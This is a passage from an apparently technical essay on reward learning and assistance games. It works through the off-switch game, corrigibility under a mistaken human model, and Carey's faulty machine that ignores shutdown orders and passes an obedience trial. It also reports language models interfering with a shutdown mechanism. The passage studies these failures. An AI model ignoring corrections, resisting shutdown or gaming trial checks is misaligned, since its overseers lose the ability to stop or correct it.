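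Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, calculate the worst case for a learner that lacks some of the relevant features. Suppose the true reward has a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.6 on avoiding one particular street, and the learner can't recognise that street. Its "teaching risk" is then 0.6, the length of the part of the reward it can't see. Even if the learner matches the driver perfectly on every feature it knows,

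lost reward ≤ teaching risk × largest possible difference in feature totals between two policies

More demonstrations can improve the match on known features, but they leave the teaching risk unchanged.

Haug and colleagues show that a perfect demonstration can mislead a learner that lacks some of the features the reward depends on. In their example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise the middle square but can't tell the others apart. An expert walks to the right-hand end and steps back and forth between the last two squares, earning an average of 0.75 per step. The learner can't distinguish this from stepping back and forth at the left-hand end, which earns −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner may still choose the wrong side, but it then earns −0.25. Their main remedy is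 to teach the learner new features, starting with the one that most reduces the teaching risk. This requires a teacher who knows the true reward and which features the learner lacks.

### Collecting different evidence

Moving the far café can distinguish explanations that make the same predictions in the original layout. When it is five steps away, a value of 0.91 implies that the person will pick the near café 77% of the time, but the impatient person picks it 90% of the time. A hundred visits would usually be enough to show the difference. This is another reason to let the learner choose varied environments, as Villin and colleagues do. Such environments can expose a wrong human model as well as resolve ambiguity under a correct one.

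The assistant still has to work out what caused the misfit. Suppose it adds a dislike of walking to the reward. If the far café is worth 1.12 and each extra step carries a penalty of 0.09, the new reward reproduces the choices in both layouts exactly. The assistant passes its own check again, still prefers the near café in the original layout, and now believes something false about walking. A third layout, with the far café two steps away, would reveal this mistake, because the new reward predicts that the person will choose the near café 53% of the time, but they choose it 35% of the time. Each added feature may need another layout to test it, and such tests are much harder to arrange for careers or medical treatments than for cafés.

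A well-chosen question can help more than another layout. The assistant could ask which café the person would prefer if both were right in front of them. Delay then doesn't affect the choice, so the impatient person picks the far café more than 99% of the time, while the lukewarm customer picks it 39% of the time. From the impatient person's answers, the assistant infers the true value of 2. If the question places both cafés one step away, impatience still shrinks the difference between them and the assistant infers 1.63, which is enough for the right decision.

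The assistant mustn't simply add the answers to the old record, though. If it pools 100 answers to the first question with 100 ordinary visits and keeps its mistaken model of human behaviour, the best-fitting value is 1.20 and it barely favours the far café. With 1,000 visits and the same 100 answers, the value falls back to 0.98 and it chooses the near one, because the misread visits now outweigh the answers. To avoid this, the assistant has to know which source to trust, or notice that no single value explains both.

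*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that chooses its questions based on what earlier demonstrations left out. For example, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget about the distance to people. The robot sorts its features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pairs of movements it expects to learn the most from and asks the person to compare them.

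In simulations of a robot arm, this recovered the reward faster than the standard way of choosing questions, with an average improvement of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. The main drawback, if the original demonstrations were sound, is that the robot can wrongly class a well-taught feature as neglected. When this happened, it discarded good evidence and did worse at first, until the answers to its questions made up for the loss.

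The robot can also tell people which neglected feature to concentrate on. Its model of their answers then gives each feature l its own rationality parameter:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ·wₗ·(φₗ(first) − φₗ(second))))

where φₗ is the amount of the feature in a movement and wₗ is its weight in the reward. For features the person has been told to ignore, βₗ is zero. The instruction thus changes the person's behaviour to suit the model, instead of changing the model to suit the person.

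Merker and colleagues tested both ideas on twelve people, who answered ten questions for each task. The corrected starting beliefs and the instructions each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and they worked better together. The instructions also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to identify those features itself.

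Instructions can also hide information. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that used instructions improved at first and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how people balanced that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

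Language-model developers could try something similar with their raters. In the earlier taxi example, raters who judged clips by regret misled a learner that assumed they were summing rewards. The developer could ask them to count only what happens in the clip. Raters who managed this would be indifferent between driving towards the destination and away from it, and the learner would correctly infer that a minute of driving carries the same penalty in either direction. If they managed it only for some clips, their answers would fit neither the regret model nor the summed-reward model.

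## What does a confidently mistaken assistant do when people correct it?

It may ignore the correction. After ten visits, the café assistant is almost certain that the far café is worth 0.91 to the person, when it is really worth 2. It is about to turn in at the near café when the person says "stop". An assistant that was still unsure would have a good reason to listen, because the person knows something it doesn't, but this one may treat the instruction as one of the person's occasional mistakes.

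### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine gains by letting a person stop it. The machine wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the person, and U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let the person decide. Its incentive to let the person decide is

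Δ = E[ U × P(person allows the plan | U) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

In the café example, the assistant plans to turn in at the near café, but if the person stops it, they walk on to the far one. By the person's considered standard, turning in gains 0.168 if the far café is worth 0.91 and loses 0.765 if it is worth 2. Suppose the assistant gives the true value, 2, a probability of 10%. Turning in at once is then worth 0.9 × 0.168 − 0.1 × 0.765, or about 0.075. If the person never makes mistakes, letting them decide is worth 0.9 × 0.168, or 0.151, so the assistant's incentive to let them decide is the difference, 0.076.

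But the assistant assumes that people make mistakes. With β = 5, it expects the person to stop it 98% of the time if the near café is worse, and 30% of the time even if the near café is better. This lowers the incentive to 0.029. The table shows what happens at other levels of confidence.

| Probability given to the true value | Incentive if the person never errs | Incentive with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
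| 50% | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 0.091 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.038 | −0.011 |
| 1% | 0.008 | −0.043 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.051 |

When its confidence in the truth is below about 6%, the assistant expects to do better by ignoring the person. An assistant that starts out 99% sure of the truth falls to that level after about four average visits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by deferring to someone who makes no mistakes. If it is certain of U, however, it has no reason to defer to anyone else. For a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

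Δ = σ² × (average slope of P(allow) as U rises) − |μ| × P(person overrules the machine's best guess)

The second term is the machine's expected loss if interruptions were random. As the posterior narrows, σ² shrinks and only this term remains, whether or not μ is correct.

Ignoring people is sometimes the right decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Making every machine very unsure isn't a good solution, because in simulations, machines with more uncertainty than the evidence justified were less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

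The result also depends on the game being so simple. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a machine that is told to switch off in the first of 100 rounds. The machine learns only that its first plan was bad, so it stays on to propose another. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "off" fixes this. But the machine may still ignore people who make mistakes, or stop asking questions because they take up people's time. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient machines mostly paused instead of carrying out the rejected plan. A commenter on their post argues that human mistakes do little harm if the machine knows exactly what kind they are, and that the real danger is a wrong model of those mistakes.

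### Starting out obedient

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. With a correct model of the person, a robot that acts on its posterior average does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The robots in the paper's simulations, which had ten actions and ten reward features, estimated the reward by maximum likelihood instead. As they learned, they became less obedient, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person, and their advantage over an obedient robot rose to its maximum. When the person's orders were noisier, this maximum was larger but took longer to reach.

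Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too much, and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Suppose a driver can choose a route that takes 10, 15 or 20 minutes, and orders the 15-minute one for its view. If the robot's only feature is time, it will prefer either the fastest route or the slowest. No weight on time makes the middle route the single best choice, so the robot disobeys the very first order. Robots with surplus features were more obedient at first, and still reached the full advantage in the end because they could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight.

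Milli and colleagues suggest starting with a trial period in which the robot always obeys. For each order, it fits a reward to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its choice often differs from the order, its features are probably inadequate, and it should keep obeying permanently. A ten-order trial improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

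The café assistant would pass this check because it can explain an order to go to the near café by giving the far one a low value, and the opposite order by giving it a high value. It would then start making its own decisions with a mistaken discount factor, which the check was not designed to detect.

### A machine with a sign error

The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person knows the reward and a machine must learn it while helping them. Later papers usually call such games assistance games. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when the machine contains a programming error.

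In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1 to the person, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error that turns −50 into 54. This machine values the risky plan at 2 or more whatever the person knows, so no order can stop it from choosing that plan. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky plan is harmful, which lowers the person's average outcome across all cases by 2.5. The most they can gain is 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to continuing.

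Suppose the designer instead forces the machine to obey the off switch. The person can then order the safe plan and shut down any machine that starts on the risky one, for an average gain of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will. The designer could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then machines without the error would shut down too. The designer could also compensate the machine for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. The machine would then keep the switch if avoiding it were even slightly worse, but would avoid it for even a tiny benefit.

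Carey also describes a machine that passes the trial period with a perfect score. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will always take that action, and then takes the bad one itself. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will ignore every instruction to do so.

Carey's calculations concern errors in the reward function, but Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems with trivial changes to the examples, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related ones. The theorems about deference assume that the machine's posterior is correct, so they don't protect against any of these errors. A wrong human model breaks that assumption too, but the café assistant is in a better position than Carey's faulty machine because it still gives the true value some probability, so the right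 evidence could correct it.

### Can corrections repair the belief?

Corrections can fix a confident assistant's mistake if its model of human behaviour is correct. When people keep stopping it, it should eventually work out that they don't like where it is going. The café assistant, however, interprets corrections with the same mistaken model it used to interpret the visits, so it may misread the corrections too.

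Suppose the person's corrections reflect their considered view, so that they stop the assistant 98% of the time when it heads for the near café. The assistant assumes that even someone who values the far café at only 0.91 would stop it 30% of the time by mistake. Each "stop" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true value by only

0.979 / 0.302 ≈ 3.2

After a typical record of ten visits, the assistant puts the odds against the true value at about 12 million to one. One "stop" reduces them to just under 4 million to one, so the assistant dismisses it as noise and goes in anyway. It walks on to the far café only after 13 "stops" in a row. With a record of 100 visits, it would need about 170, and with 1,000 visits, about 1,760.

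Each correction moves the assistant's belief in the right direction, but ordinary visits move it back. A visit adds an average of 2.08 nats of evidence for the wrong value, while a considered decision about whether to stop the assistant removes an average of 1.08. The person would have to make nearly two such decisions per visit to keep the assistant from growing more confident in the wrong value.

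Corrections help even less if the person makes them in the same impatient state as their other choices. The person then lets the assistant go into the near café 70% of the time, and the assistant counts this as approval. Each chance to correct it has the same effect as another visit, so closer supervision makes it more confident in the wrong value.

The assistant could learn faster by trusting corrections more. If it assumed that people's corrections were wrong only 1% of the time, each correction would multiply the odds by 99, and four would undo the ten visits. But a few careless corrections could then easily mislead it. To set the right level of trust, it would need to know that the person is more reliable when correcting it than when choosing a café, and its model of human behaviour leaves out that kind of fact.

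Bobu and colleagues show how a robot arm can misread a correction or ignore it. In one example, a person pushes the arm to keep a coffee cup upright, but its reward function includes only the distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly learns a preference about this distance and starts moving up and down. When it estimates β for each push, it moves smoothly but ignores the correction. They acknowledge that a robot may need much more human input to tell a missing feature from slight noise.

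*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the moment when a person intervenes as a further clue to their goal. In the café example, someone who objects as soon as the assistant turns towards the door may feel more strongly than someone who objects at the counter. But the first person may just have been paying more attention, so the assistant needs a model of when people speak up as well as why.

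### Recent work on assistance games

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example where even a perfectly rational person can't correct the robot. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape. The robot assumes that the person chooses as if building alone, so it expects a block at the side for certain under the first shape and half the time under the second. If it starts with a probability b for the first shape, then after seeing a block at the side its posterior is

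2b / (1 + b)

With b = 20%, this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below a third, the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose with the robot's reaction in mind. It takes a block at the side as a clear signal for the first shape, whatever it believed before. In the calculated example, this makes the robot fully correctable. As with the pavement and the grass, the robot can misread the choice if the person isn't teaching, because someone who wants the second shape may also put their block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test the remedy with real people.

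A machine can also have good reasons not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant gets code from another agent for deleting some files, and checks it. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, and only the person knows which system they have. All four combinations are equally likely.

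| The person's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. Not asking about old-style code is the best policy even though both sides share the same goal and the person makes no mistakes, so a machine's failure to ask doesn't show that it has learned the wrong reward.

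Other recent work keeps the assumption that causes the problem here. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a machine must be uncertain to defer to someone who makes mistakes, but assumes that both sides know the machine's prior, which it calls unlikely in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also allows for human error but assumes that the machine knows the parameters of the human model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for building tasks in Minecraft and stresses that they need an accurate model of the people they help.

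Some researchers prefer methods that don't rely on the machine's uncertainty about the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine separate safety objectives that always take priority over its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. If such methods work, a machine with a badly wrong posterior would still let people stop it, but it would keep making bad decisions whenever nobody stepped in.

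No published study appears to have tested whether a deployed assistant becomes harder to correct as it grows more confident in a wrong reward. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Such interference is worrying for other reasons, but a model could interfere without having inferred anything about what a person wants.

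Closer evidence comes from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), which tested whether language models can ignore stored preferences that are irrelevant to a request. In one version of the test, people correctly ignored them in 86% of cases, compared with 6% to 38% for the models. More capable base models did worse. For example, a model asked for a present for a cat might draw on the user's liking for lively reunions and suggest something for a party. The models relied too heavily on stored preferences, but the test didn't measure how they responded to correction.
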